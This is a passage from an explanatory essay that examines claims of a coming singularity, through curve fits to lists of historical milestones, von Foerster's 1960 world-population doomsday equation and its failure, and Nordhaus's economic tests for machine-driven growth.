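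The largest factual question is how growth would change if machines could replace human workers. In Hanson's model, growth becomes at least ten times as fast, while Walsh's argument about diminishing returns suggests that the machines might improve quickly for a while and then stall. The answer depends on how many jobs still need a person and how hard each further improvement is, however people define a singularity.

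## Do the milestones of history converge on a date?

Kurzweil has no unit for progress in general, but a dated list of major events seems to make one unnecessary. If equally important events follow one another at ever shorter intervals, change is speeding up, whatever progress consists of. His chart "Countdown to Singularity", in his 2005 book, relies on this idea. Its points lie close to a straight line that seems to lead to a date not far ahead. Researchers who fitted curves to this and similar lists got final dates between 1981 and 2058, and one of them also fitted a curve with no final date.

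### What the chart plots

Each point on the chart is an event. Its horizontal position shows how many years ago the event happened, and its height shows how many years passed before the next event on the list. Multicellular life, for example, appeared a billion years ago, and the next milestone followed 570 million years later. The industrial revolution began 225 years before 2000, and the next milestone came 125 years later.

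Andrey Korotayev works in Big History, a field that treats the universe, life and humanity as one continuous story. His paper *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018) describes three versions of the chart. One uses a logarithmic scale only for the intervals, and the other two use logarithmic scales on both axes. Korotayev could find the source of only one of the two fully logarithmic versions, which Kurzweil calls "Canonical Milestones". Its data came from Modis, a critic of Kurzweil.

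If the points on such a chart form a straight line with a slope of 1, an event ten times as old is followed by an interval ten times as long. In that case, the interval after an event at date t is (T − t)/C, where T is the final date and C is a constant. The number of events per year is one divided by the interval, or C/(T − t), which is a hyperbola with its singularity at T. If C is 2, each interval takes up half of the time left, so infinitely many events fit in before T.

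Exponential growth would produce quite different intervals. Those on Modis's list shrink from 6 billion years to 45 years, which takes 27 halvings. If the halvings were evenly spread over ten billion years, each would take about 370 million years. By the time of the first primates, which the list puts at 55 million years ago, the intervals would have been down to about 50 years, but the chart shows an interval of 26 million years at that point. Kurzweil's usual figure, a pace that doubles every ten years, fits even less well. Extended back from 2000, it puts the rate in the year 1000 at less than one milestone every 10³¹ years.

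The word "exponential" fits if the horizontal axis counts events instead of years, because each interval is roughly a constant fraction of the one before. But even infinitely many intervals that shrink this way add up to a finite time. Kurzweil says his growth is always finite, yet his chart implies a date by which infinitely many milestones will have happened. Korotayev finds it strange that Kurzweil missed this, since the book uses the same type of curve to illustrate a mathematical singularity a few pages after the chart.

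### Two lists and two hyperbolas

The Russian physicist Alexander Panov had already taken the step that makes the pattern easier to see, which is to plot the number of events per year instead of the interval between them. Korotayev did the same with 27 of Modis's milestones and searched for the final date that gave the best fit. With y as the number of milestones per year, he found:

y = 2.054/(2029 − t)

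The fitted curve accounts for 99.89% of the variation in the data (R² = 0.9989). Korotayev estimated the power of (2029 − t) from the data instead of fixing it at 1, as in a simple hyperbola, and got 1.003.

Panov had compiled a list of his own, with 20 "biospheric revolutions" from the origin of life to the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991. Korotayev got almost the same result from it:

y = 1.886/(2027 − t)

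Here R² is 0.9991 and the fitted power is 1.01. Both equations give a rate of about one major change per billion years two billion years ago, one per thousand years around the time of Christ, and one per century around 1830.

Korotayev had serious doubts about the selection and dating of both lists until he saw how closely the two equations agreed. Modis worked in Geneva and Panov in Moscow, neither knew of the other's list, and they had no source in common. Eighteen of Panov's thirty sources were Russian works. Only one milestone appears on both lists with roughly the same name and date. Korotayev was also struck that Heinz von Foerster's 1960 equation for world population has the same form and nearly the same singularity date.

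Korotayev reads the 2029 date as a sign of a turning point rather than a coming explosion. World population stopped following its hyperbola in the early 1970s, decades before the final date, and its growth has been slowing since. He thinks the pace of milestones has begun to slow in the same way. Sergey Grinchenko, whose own series gave a final date of 1981, also expected a slowdown afterwards.

The milestones themselves provide little evidence for this reading. Korotayev's equation predicts an interval of 38 years after the 1950 milestone, and the actual interval was 45 years, which is well within the usual scatter. His case for a slowdown therefore depends on the comparison with population and on other studies of economic and technical growth.

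### An S-curve through the same points

Modis also expects a slowdown, but he derives it from the list. He used a histogram to find clusters among 302 events from other people's timelines of cosmic, biological and human history. Each cluster became one of 28 "canonical" milestones, dated by the average date of its events. The first is the big bang, which is not among Korotayev's 27.

To measure change, Modis defines a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. If all milestones are equally important, the change is inversely proportional to that time. His figures for "change" are therefore calculated from the intervals between milestones, without any separate measurement of how much agriculture or the printing press changed the world.

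Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, repeats the two forecasts he derived from these figures two decades earlier. In one, change grows by a constant factor from each milestone to the next. In the other, accumulated change follows an S-curve, so the change per milestone rises to a peak and then falls.

| Next milestones | S-curve | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
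| 29th | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30th | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31st | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32nd | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33rd | 2515 | 2021 |

The exponential here is a function of milestone number instead of years, so it has a final date, which Modis puts at around 2022. By then, milestones would have to arrive every six days. The S-curve is steepest in the 1990s and symmetrical, so the future intervals between milestones roughly repeat the past ones in reverse. Modis concludes that people born in the 1940s will see more change than anyone before or after them. The same symmetry implies that the universe would end in about 15 billion years.

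The two curves fit about equally well except at the most recent point. In the exponential, change slightly more than doubles with each milestone, so the 50-year interval from 1900 to 1950 should have been followed by one of about 24 years. The next interval was 45 years, ending with the internet and the sequencing of the human genome. If Modis had added the first personal computers at around 1975, the last few intervals would be 123, 50, 25 and 20 years, and the evidence of a slowdown would be much weaker. The estimated peak of change therefore depends on whether the list includes the personal computer.

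In the 2024 paper, Modis adds an argument from physics. When cream mixes into coffee, the complexity of the pattern rises and then falls, and he expects the complexity of the world to do the same. But that result applies to a closed system, and Modis describes the world of his milestones as open. Even if the analogy holds, the peak could come a billion years from now rather than in the 1990s. Modis also says that Magee and Devezas's 2011 paper, which uses social changes on shorter timescales, corroborates his conclusion.

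Modis forecasts when the next milestones will come, but not what they will be. He suggests that a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics and other fields could be the milestone of 2033. One of his sources, the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer, had listed two future milestones without dates. Humans devastate other species and the environment in the first and disappear in the second.

### Milestones as combinations

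*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) proposes a mechanism for why milestones would speed up, which a fitted curve alone does not explain. In this mechanism, new things arise from combinations of existing ones. M existing elements can combine in pairs, threes and larger groups. Larger combinations are less likely to work, so each element added to a combination multiplies its chance of success by a number α between 0 and 1. Summed over all combinations, the rate of new milestones is approximately proportional to (1 + α)ᴹ.

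Each new milestone then multiplies the rate by 1 + α, which Bellina and colleagues estimate at 1.67 for Modis's list and 1.84 for Panov's. If ρ is the rate, the model gives dρ/dt = βρ², where β is the natural logarithm of 1 + α. This equation describes hyperbolic growth, so the model produces Korotayev's curve from a few assumptions about invention.

This account is plausible for technology, since a smartphone combines a telephone, a computer and a camera. It's less clear what combining the fall of Rome with the first flowering plants would mean. Nobody has measured α independently, so the only evidence for its value is the dates it is supposed to explain.

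This model gives final dates of 2058 for Modis's list, give or take 18 years, and 2016 for Panov's, give or take three. Bellina and colleagues attribute the differences from Korotayev mostly to fitting technique. But they also count Modis's "years ago" back from 2020, whereas he counted from 2000, so they place the transistor and the discovery of DNA's structure in 1970 and the internet in 2015. Correcting this moves the date for Modis's list from 2058 to 2038, much closer to Korotayev's 2029.

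Bellina and colleagues also argue that the singularity appears only because the equation treats time as continuous. If a computer updates the model in fixed steps of, say, a year, the total is finite on every date, although it soon becomes enormous. But to forecast milestones, they step from one event to the next. They get one milestone in 2045 and another in 2065, and conclude that the model continues past its singularity. Extending their calculation gives intervals of 30, 20, 13 and 9 years, and so on, each about a third shorter than the last. These add up to a finite time, so the stepwise forecast also has a final date, around 2100. With the dates corrected, the two milestones move to 2025 and 2045, and the final date to around 2080.

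| List | Fitted by | Final date |
|---|---|---|
| Modis's | Modis, exponential | about 2022 |
| Modis's | Korotayev | 2029 |
| Modis's | Bellina and colleagues | 2058, or 2038 with the dates corrected |
| Modis's | Modis, S-curve | none, with the peak in the 1990s |
| Panov's | Panov | 2004 |
| Panov's | Korotayev | 2027 |
| Panov's | Bellina and colleagues | 2016 |

### Why the fits are so good

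An R² of 0.999 is easy to get here, though it would be extraordinary in most of the social sciences. On Modis's list, every event is between 1.5 and 4 times as old as the next one, apart from the last pair. The interval after an event is therefore between a third and three quarters of the event's age. That is a lot of scatter, but it almost disappears on a scale that runs from decades to billions of years. Even 27 dates placed at random on a logarithmic scale between ten billion years ago and five years ago would typically give an R² of about 0.97.

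Some of the remaining regularity comes from how events were merged. Modis used logarithmic time buckets for his histogram, so older events must be further apart to count separately. His Cambrian milestone includes the first vertebrates, the first trees and the first reptiles, which appeared over a span of more than a hundred million years. In the twentieth century, events 50 years apart can count as separate milestones.

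The intervals between milestones depend heavily on how events are grouped. The 1950 milestone combines nuclear energy, the transistor, the structure of DNA and Sputnik with the Second World War and the Cold War. If the first atomic bomb (1945), the transistor (1947), the structure of DNA (1953) and Sputnik (1957) were separate milestones, the intervals between them would be two, six and four years, with another 38 years before the internet. The list would then show a burst of change in mid-century and a long lull after it.

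The good fit also constrains the final date very little. Moving that date from 2029 to 2129 adds 100 years to the time left after each milestone, an increase of only 4% for classical Greece and far less for anything before farming. The date therefore depends almost entirely on the last few milestones, and they imply different dates. If each interval takes up half of the time left, the time left after a milestone equals the interval that just ended. The table applies this rule to the last four intervals on Modis's list.

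| From | To | Interval | Final date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaissance, 1461 | Industrial revolution, 1775 | 314 years | 2089 |
| Industrial revolution, 1775 | Modern physics and electricity, 1900 | 125 years | 2025 |
| Modern physics and electricity, 1900 | DNA and nuclear energy, 1950 | 50 years | 2000 |
| DNA and nuclear energy, 1950 | Internet, 1995 | 45 years | 2040 |

Some of the entries are also doubtful. In the version Kurzweil used, people invented agriculture 11,000 years ago and techniques for starting fires 19,200 years ago. Modis's later tables swap the two labels but keep the dates. His list puts the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs at 55 million years ago, because he averaged it with other events, while Panov puts the extinction at 66 million. Errors of this size barely move a point on a logarithmic chart, so they don't ruin the fit. But because the curve fits equally well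 with agriculture and fire-starting swapped, the fit is not good evidence that either belongs on the list.

### How independent are the lists?

Modis acknowledges weaknesses in his sources. Only twelve of his fifteen timelines were independent. Boyer's had no dates, so Modis supplied them, and another consisted of Modis's own guesses. One came from an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for his class. Only Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar" gave dates for the whole range from the big bang to the twentieth century. The others came from specialists who concentrated on the periods they knew.

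Korotayev's comparison of Modis and Panov rules out copying, but two people can learn the same divisions of time from different books. Many of Panov's revolutions are standard boundaries from geology, archaeology and history, such as the beginning of the Mesozoic era, the Acheulean period and the Middle Ages. Scholars can divide recent times more finely because more evidence survives from them. Both lists therefore probably share a bias towards the present, even though they have no sources in common.

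Modis wonders whether there is any acceleration at all. Someone told him he should have included Facebook in his list of milestones, as it was just as important as the internet. He asks whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, or whether anyone will have heard of Facebook in a thousand years. People remember recent events better than old ones, and he thinks this alone could explain why the milestones crowd near the present. If so, his S-curve has the same problem as the exponential, since he places the peak of change within a few years of when he compiled the list.

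### The historian of 1525

The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who had found a convergence of his own, gives the clearest version of this objection in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*. He first noticed a pattern in computing. The first mechanical calculator dates from 1623, Charles Babbage's design for a programmable computer from the 1830s, the theory and first working computers from the 1930s, and the World Wide Web from 1990. The intervals are roughly 200, 100 and 50 years, so he expected another radical change by 2015 and a convergence between 2030 and 2040. He didn't specify what that change would be, so almost any major advance of that decade could count.

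Schmidhuber then extended the pattern to all of human history. He measured time back from 2040 in 80-year lifetimes and found a turning point each time the distance halved.

| Lifetimes before 2040 | Approximate date | Turning point |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 39,000 BC | Modern humans spread from Africa |
| 256 | 18,000 BC | Bow and arrow |
| 128 | 8200 BC | Agriculture and permanent settlements |
| 64 | 3100 BC | Writing and the first high civilisations |
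| 32 | 500 BC | Greek science and democracy |
| 16 | 760 | Printing in China and the spread of Islam |
| 8 | 1400 | Mongol Empire, Renaissance and printing in Europe |
| 4 | 1720 | Enlightenment and early steam engines |
| 2 | 1880 | Electricity, combustion engines and modern medicine |
| 1 | 1960 | Computers, spacecraft and the structure of DNA |
| ½ | 2000 | Personal computers and the World Wide Web |

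Schmidhuber (2007) added two more steps in *2006*, a survey of 75 years of AI. By about 2020 many computers would have much more raw power than a human brain, and around 2030 machines might begin runaway self-improvement. He allows an error of not much more than 10% in each date, but the turning points are also broad. The one for 1400 includes the Reformation, which came more than a century later. With this much room, a historian could very likely find something important near each date.

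Schmidhuber gives the best reasons for doubting his own result. He was born in 1963 and admits he would very much like to see the convergence, but can't expect to live long past 2040. He also points out that Kurzweil used only lists by present-day historians. Schmidhuber imagines a historian in 1525 who noted the arrival of printing in Europe around 1444, the European rediscovery of America 48 years later, and the Reformation 24 years after that. If the intervals kept halving, to 12 years, then 6, then 3, history would converge around 1540.

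He suggests that people and history books give equal space to ever longer periods as they go further back. The events of two to four lifetimes ago might get as much space as those of four to eight, or eight to sixteen. A list compiled this way has the same number of events in each doubling of age, so its events per year are proportional to 1/(now − t). This is the same hyperbola that Korotayev found, with the present as its final date. Memory alone would therefore make the milestones converge close to the time of writing, in any century.

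Schmidhuber's historian of 1525 is imaginary, and he offers no real list from that time. To test his idea, someone could fit a separate hyperbola to the turning points in world histories from 1600, 1750 and 1900. If later histories gave later final dates, memory would be the better explanation. Kurzweil and Korotayev would have a much stronger case if the final dates all fell in the twenty-first century.

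Memory can't explain the whole pattern, though. Panov's list includes 2 to 2.5 billion years in which cells without nuclei were the only life on Earth, so it isn't missing a forgotten industrial revolution from that period. Farming, writing and steam engines all arrived within roughly the last 12,000 years. The lists therefore support the modest claim that human culture changes faster than biological evolution and that industrial societies change faster than early farming ones. Hanson's switches between growth modes fit that claim as well as a smooth hyperbola does, and so do many other patterns.

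### Overdue milestones

Modis also objected in 2012 that the exponential pattern requires more milestones in 2025 alone than in the whole twentieth century, which has three on his list if 1900 counts. His own exponential doesn't imply this, because it becomes infinite around 2022 and gives no number for 2025. Korotayev's equation for the same list puts the milestones after the internet in about 2011, 2020, 2024 and 2026, with none in 2025. His equation for Panov's list puts one milestone in 2025.

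A curve of this kind produces more than three milestones in a single year only at the very end. In Korotayev's fit to Modis's list, that year is 2028, which contains infinitely many milestones. Modis's claim would be right for a curve that ended at the end of 2025. If the pace instead doubled every ten years, as Kurzweil says, starting from one milestone per 45 years in 1995, it would reach only about one every six years by 2025.

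Modis has a stronger argument when he says that milestones are overdue. According to his exponential curve, five should have occurred between 2009 and 2021, but he sees none that compares with the internet, DNA or nuclear energy. Supporters of Kurzweil might propose deep learning, gene editing and large language models. Modis prepared the argument for a symposium in September 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, and he allows that advances in AI could contribute to the milestone he expects in 2033.

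If historians came to regard the language models of 2022 as a milestone, the latest interval would be 27 years, down from 45, so the intervals would be shrinking again. Modis's S-curve would have missed its first forecast by eleven years, and the halving rule would give a final date of 2049. If historians don't, the list will have no milestone for three decades, as the S-curve predicts. The hyperbola rules out a gap that long.

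## Have population and the economy been heading for a singularity?

World population is a cleaner test of whether history has been heading for a singularity than a list of milestones, because it doesn't depend on historians' choices of which events to count. It is also the basis for the only exactly dated prediction of a singularity whose date has arrived. In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two of his students at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in the journal *Science*. Their formula fitted estimates of world population since the time of Christ and gave an infinite population on that date.

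### The doomsday equation

Crowding slows the growth of most animal populations. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply until they have to compete for food, and their numbers follow an S-curve. Von Foerster and his students argued that people are different because they can communicate. The more people there are, the better they can work together against hunger and disease, so a larger population should have a higher percentage growth rate. They tested this on 24 estimates of world population and got:

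N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. The power of 0.99 came from the data and is close enough to 1 that the curve is almost exactly a simple hyperbola, on which the growth rate is proportional to N. The population estimates typically lay about 7% from the curve. The year 2026.87 corresponds to 13 November 2026, with a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

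The formula divides 179 billion by the number of years left until doomsday, raised to the power 0.99. In 1960, with 66.87 years left, it gives a population of 2.8 billion, close to the true figure of 3 billion. In 2020, with 6.87 years left, it gives about 27 billion, but the world had fewer than 8 billion people. On the day before doomsday it gives 62 trillion, which would leave each person about two square metres of land. The paper said its readers' great-great-grandchildren "will be squeezed to death".

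The formula also fails when extended too far into the past. It puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. Von Foerster and his students pointed this out themselves, with some amusement.

It is hard to tell how serious they were. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really expect an infinite population and was using the equation to attract attention. The predicted date, 13 November 2026, is his 115th birthday, as Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* notes. The historian Alan MacEachern writes in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* that von Foerster had trained as a magician and always kept up the performance in public. When *Science* sent him a letter about the paper, he wrote a withering reply, then had to revise it in a hurry because the letter was a joke.

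The paper proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the population steady as a thermostat holds a temperature. Birth rates would have to fall by about half, to slightly more than two children per family, and the authors mentioned heavy taxes on larger families as one way to achieve this.

### When the curve failed

*Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) gives the years in which the population reached each of its first six billions. The United Nations dates the next two to 2011 and 2022. The last column shows when the formula reaches each total.

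| Population | Actual year | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1804 | 1838 |
| 2 billion | 1927 | 1933 |
| 3 billion | 1960 | 1965 |
| 4 billion | 1974 | 1980 |
| 5 billion | 1987 | 1990 |
| 6 billion | 1999 | 1996 |
| 7 billion | 2011 | 2000 |
| 8 billion | 2022 | 2004 |

For more than thirty years after the paper came out, there were more people than it had predicted. In 1987, the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published a follow-up in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, says that population was still ahead in 1994, while IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) says it fell behind around 1993. The actual population dropped below the formula's prediction in 1994 or 1995, so both are about right.

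Population growth fell below the rate the formula required about twenty years before the size of the population showed that the formula was failing. The formula requires annual growth of 0.99 divided by the number of years left until the singularity, which is 1.5% in 1960 and 2.1% in 1980. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and had fallen to about 1.8% by 1980.

About 8.3 billion people were alive as 13 November 2026 approached, according to the Slovenian report *'Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026'*. In the same report, the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen remarks that von Foerster's picture was correct at exactly the moment it stopped being correct. Tiroler Tageszeitung describes a comment in *Science* by the economist Javier Birchenall, who thought the mistake was to treat a passing demographic change as a timeless law. He did not object to the mathematics.

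Researchers marked the day with a "Doomsday Conference" in Vienna. According to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026), many of them laughed at the forecast but debated whether warning of a catastrophe can help prevent it. The world's birth rate has fallen to slightly less than half its 1960 level, as von Foerster asked, but no government built a peoplo-stat, and nobody has shown that his warning affected how many children people had.

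The forecast failed because it assumed that the growth rate itself would keep rising. If population had instead grown exponentially from 1960, at the formula's rate for that year, it would have reached about 8 billion by November 2026, less than 5% below the actual figure. Some press coverage, including UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026), wrongly calls the model exponential.

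### People make ideas, and ideas make people

In a 1993 paper on population and technology since one million BC, the economist Michael Kremer gave the standard explanation for why the curve fits for centuries. Ideas are unusual because everyone can use the same one at once. If each person has a small chance of inventing something useful, twice as many people will produce twice as many inventions, and all of them will benefit from every invention.

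Kremer combined this with the theory of Thomas Malthus, who thought that whenever food was plentiful, people would have more children until they were poor again. Let A be the level of technology and P the population. With a fixed amount of land, output is A × P^α, where α is less than 1 because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before. Output per person is A/P^(1−α). If births and deaths keep this at subsistence level, P^(1−α) must rise in proportion to A. When α is one half, for example, a technology twice as productive supports four times as many people.

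The last step is to assume that technology grows at a percentage rate of gP, where g is a constant and P, the population, is the number of possible inventors. Population then grows at the rate gP/(1−α), so dP/dt is proportional to P². This is the equation for hyperbolic growth, which produces von Foerster's curve.

Readers of *1960 the year the singularity was cancelled*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, questioned the assumption about inventors. One suspected that progress on a problem depends on the cleverest person working on it, not on the number of people. This objection is weakened by the fact that a larger population can work on more problems at once. A more serious worry is that new ideas may get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Suppose that every doubling of technology halves the growth rate that a given number of inventors can achieve. In Kremer's model, population growth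 is then proportional to P^α instead of P. This delays the singularity but doesn't prevent it, because each advance also brings more inventors.

Kremer also tested his theory by comparing regions that had been isolated from one another. When the ice sheets melted about 12,000 years ago, rising seas cut the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island off from the Old World and from one another. His theory predicts that the regions with the most people would advance fastest. By 1500 the Old World had the highest population density and the best technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, in order of size. The people of Flinders Island had died out. Five regions are a small sample, and they also differed in climate and in which plants and animals people could domesticate. But the result is much harder to explain away than a curve fitted to guesses about ancient populations.

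### The missing children

The loop depends on people turning extra output into extra children, and they stopped doing so. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) explains that the population explosion came from better medicine, hygiene and food, which kept more children alive, not from parents deciding to have more. Once parents could expect their children to survive, they had fewer, especially as they moved to cities and got access to contraception. Demographers call this change from high death and birth rates to low ones the demographic transition. The UN now expects the population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084 and then decline, whereas von Foerster's formula has it passing that number in 2009.

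Biology would have stopped the hyperbola anyway, because near the end the formula makes the population double in months and then in days, while a pregnancy takes nine months. Kremer's model can accommodate the slowdown. Once technology improves faster than people can multiply, incomes rise above subsistence, and he assumed that beyond a certain income people have fewer children as they get richer. The end of the hyperbola therefore refutes the assumption that richer societies always produce more people, but not the idea that people are the source of technology.

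### A second forecast, for 2052

Johansen and Sornette forecast a singularity even though they knew about the slowdown. They study abrupt changes, such as the failure of materials under stress, in which a long acceleration can end in a break. They looked for a similar pattern in world population, world output and several stock indices. Their basic curve is A + B(T − t)^z, where T is the critical date. If z is negative, the curve becomes infinite at T.

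| Series | Period | Critical date |
|---|---|---|
| World population | 0–1998 | 2078 |
| Dow Jones index | 1790–2000 | 2068 |
| Standard & Poor's index | 1871–2000 | 2067 |

Johansen and Sornette acknowledge that these dates are not very reliable. When they fixed the date in advance, the curve fit the population data reasonably well with 2030, 2040 or 2050. They therefore added waves to the curve that get shorter as the critical date approaches, and concluded that population and the economy were both compatible with a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years.

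The waves may be real, but a more flexible curve fits almost any data better. The three data series are also less independent than they appear, because stock prices depend on output and output depends on population. The Dow Jones index began in 1896, and the values before then are a reconstruction. Johansen and Sornette fitted the curve to the logarithm of world output, which makes output itself rise far more steeply near the end than an ordinary hyperbola.

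The most telling comparison is between their simple fit for population and von Foerster's. Von Foerster's data ended in 1958 and gave 2026, while theirs ended in 1998 and gave 2078. Forty more years of data moved the predicted date 52 years later, so the singularity looked further off in 1998 than it had in 1958. If growth keeps slowing, every new fit will give a later date.

Johansen and Sornette answer that the date is the centre of a change of regime that had already begun when population growth peaked around 1970. Eighty years is 4% of the two thousand years they studied, so on that scale the change still counts as abrupt. This makes the forecast less likely to be wrong but much less informative, because a change of regime could mean either a population that levels off at ten billion or an economy that machines make a thousand times larger.

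### Was the singularity cancelled in 1960?

The American blogger Scott Alexander applied the same reasoning to the economy. Slate Star Codex's *1960*, a 2019 post based on his conversation with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, plots how long the world economy took to double at various points in history. The doubling times shrink along a fairly straight line that points to the early twenty-first century, but they stop shrinking around 1960. Alexander concludes that the singularity "got cancelled" because people were the source of new technology and the population had stopped growing hyperbolically.

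He dates the end of von Foerster's curve to 1961, but the population didn't fall behind the curve until more than thirty years later. Population growth did stop accelerating around the early 1960s, though, and that matters more to his argument. Growth in world output has also slowed. By Angus Maddison's historical estimates, output grew by almost 5% a year between 1950 and 1973 and has since grown by about 3% a year, so its doubling time has lengthened from about 14 years to 23.

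Alexander argues that the Industrial Revolution was less of a break than it seems. On this account, total output stayed on the old curve but began growing too fast for births to keep up, so people got richer instead of more numerous. This contradicts Hanson, who sees a jump between two steady growth rates, though both accounts depend on the same poor data.

### How good are the old numbers?

Estimates of world population in the year 1 range from about 170 million to 400 million. Von Foerster's formula gives 95 million, and Johansen and Sornette use 300 million. The formula's excellent fit in 1960 therefore partly reflects what people in the 1950s believed about the Roman world. The demographer Dalkhat Ediev, quoted in Tiroler Tageszeitung, praises the model only for the period from 1600 to the middle of the twentieth century, when it matches the data extraordinarily well. Those 350 years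 are a long run of success for a formula with three constants, but far short of two thousand years.

The output figures are less reliable than the population figures. Nobody kept national accounts before modern times, so estimates for early periods mostly come from multiplying a guess at population by a guess at income per person, which historians put close to subsistence. Hyperbolic growth in population therefore produces hyperbolic growth in estimated output almost automatically, and the output curve adds little evidence beyond the population curve.

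A reader of *1960 the year the singularity was cancelled* redrew Alexander's graph and found a further problem. The horizontal axis shows years before 2020 on a logarithmic scale, which spreads out the most recent points. With 2050 or 2100 as the reference year, those points bunch together and a straight line passes close to nearly all of them, so the cancellation is much harder to see. The reader also complained that Alexander had left out some points, including periods when the economy shrank. Alexander replied with a version by Christiano that has the size of the economy on the horizontal axis. This version needs no reference year and shows the same pattern.

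The slowdown after the 1960s doesn't depend on any of this, because it appears in modern statistics. Growth before then may have followed a smooth hyperbola, or it may have come in a few separate bursts that look smooth when the data are this sparse.

### Turning money into researchers

Alexander thinks AI could bring the singularity back. For most of history, more wealth meant more food, more people and therefore more inventors. Industry replaced much of the muscle power those extra people would have supplied, but "tractors can't invent things". If machines could do research, a richer world could build more of them, and their research would make it richer still. This could happen even if the machines were not much cleverer than people.

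Such machines would have to replace researchers, not just help them. Alexander makes this point in reply to a commenter who expected AI to raise scientists' productivity first. If one AI system doubles what a scientist can do, he writes, a second one won't triple it. The scientist remains the bottleneck, and the number of scientists still depends on births and education.

Economists have known about this type of growth for decades. If a fixed share of output goes into research, and doubling research more than doubles the new knowledge it produces, the growth rate rises without limit. The Yale economist William Nordhaus (2017) says his colleagues have not taken such models seriously because productivity growth has not accelerated in recent years and because the models leave out diminishing returns to research. The productivity record comes from an economy in which people did the research,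 so it doesn't rule out a change if machines take over, but diminishing returns would still apply to research done by machines.

### Two routes through the economy

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), which appeared in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* in 2021, Nordhaus looks for signs of a singularity in ordinary American economic statistics. He defines a singularity as a boundary after which economic growth accelerates sharply because of computing and AI. He estimates that the cost of a standard computation fell by 53% a year from 1940 to the early 2010s, but points out that this implies nothing about the rest of the economy, which "does not run on bits alone" because consumers also need physical goods such as food.

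The outcome depends on how easily information can take the place of everything else, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. If the price of one good falls by 1% relative to another and people respond by buying 2% more of it relative to the other, the elasticity is 2, and the cheaper good takes a larger share of their spending. If they buy only 0.5% more, the elasticity is 0.5, and the good's share shrinks as its price falls.

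Growth could speed up in two ways. On the demand side, consumers might spend a growing share of their money on the goods that improve fastest, such as software, and less on haircuts and handmade furniture. Growth in consumption would then approach the growth rate of the information sector. Nordhaus called this a singularity too in 2015, but withdrew the label in the 2017 revision because consumption could never grow faster than the information sector.

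The supply side has no such limit. In this case firms replace workers and other inputs with computers, and the economy can invest its extra output in yet more computers. A standard formula for output is

Y = [aK^p + (1 − a)L^p]^(1/p)

where L is labour, K is capital adjusted for how productive it is, a is capital's initial share of income when K and L both start at 1, and p is 1 minus 1 divided by the elasticity. The table shows what happens if labour starts with two thirds of all income and K then becomes a thousand times as large, while the number of workers stays the same.

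| Elasticity | Output | Labour's share of income | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 times as high | almost 100% | 2.2 times as high |
| 1 | 10 times | 67% | 10 times |
| 1.25 | 31 times | 33% | 16 times |
| 2 | 126 times | 6% | 11 times |

With an elasticity of 0.5, even infinitely productive computers would raise output by only half, because labour would still limit production. With an elasticity above 1, output has no ceiling. Nordhaus's own simulation, as quoted on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, assumes an elasticity of 1.25, a constant labour force and capital that gets 10% more productive each year. If people also invest a fixed share of their income, capital eventually grows at a percentage rate that itself rises by about 10% a year. This growth is double exponential, like Kurzweil's, so Nordhaus's singularity is not a finite-time singularity.

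Wages rise in every row, so an economic singularity of this kind would make workers richer, even where labour's share of the economy almost disappears. This assumes that the elasticity stays finite, so that machines can never fully replace what people add.

### Seven tests

Nordhaus tested the demand side with American data on 89 types of consumption from 1929 to 2012. Overall, the goods whose prices fell fastest took a shrinking share of spending, whereas a demand-driven singularity would require their share to grow. People bought more of these goods as they became cheaper, but not enough to offset the lower prices, and they spent the savings on things like housing and services.

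The other six tests concern the supply side. The model predicts certain changes as a singularity approaches, and each test checks whether one of them was already happening.

| What should happen | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Spending shifts to the goods that get cheaper fastest | No |
| Productivity growth accelerates | No, it was slowing |
| Capital's share of income rises towards 100% | Yes, but slowly |
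| Prices of capital goods fall faster and faster | No |
| Capital grows faster and faster relative to output | No |
| Information technology takes over the capital stock | Yes, but slowly |
| Wage growth accelerates | No |

Two of the seven tests were therefore positive, the same result that the technology site Futurism reported for the 2015 version. Even in those two, at recent rates both shares would need about a century to reach the levels of a singularity. According to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the tests put the singularity no earlier than 2100.

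The tests are good evidence that computers had not set off a singularity by the 2010s. They are much weaker as a forecast, because they assume that the elasticity of substitution is fixed, when it depends on what machines can do at the time. A computer that can only calculate is a poor substitute for a lawyer or a scientist, and data on earlier computers cannot show how well a more capable machine would replace either. Nordhaus recognises how much depends on machines' abilities. He discusses the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1965 that computers would be able to do anything a person can do but would not greatly accelerate productivity. Nordhaus thinks that if the first claim were true, the second would probably be false.

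### The indicators since then

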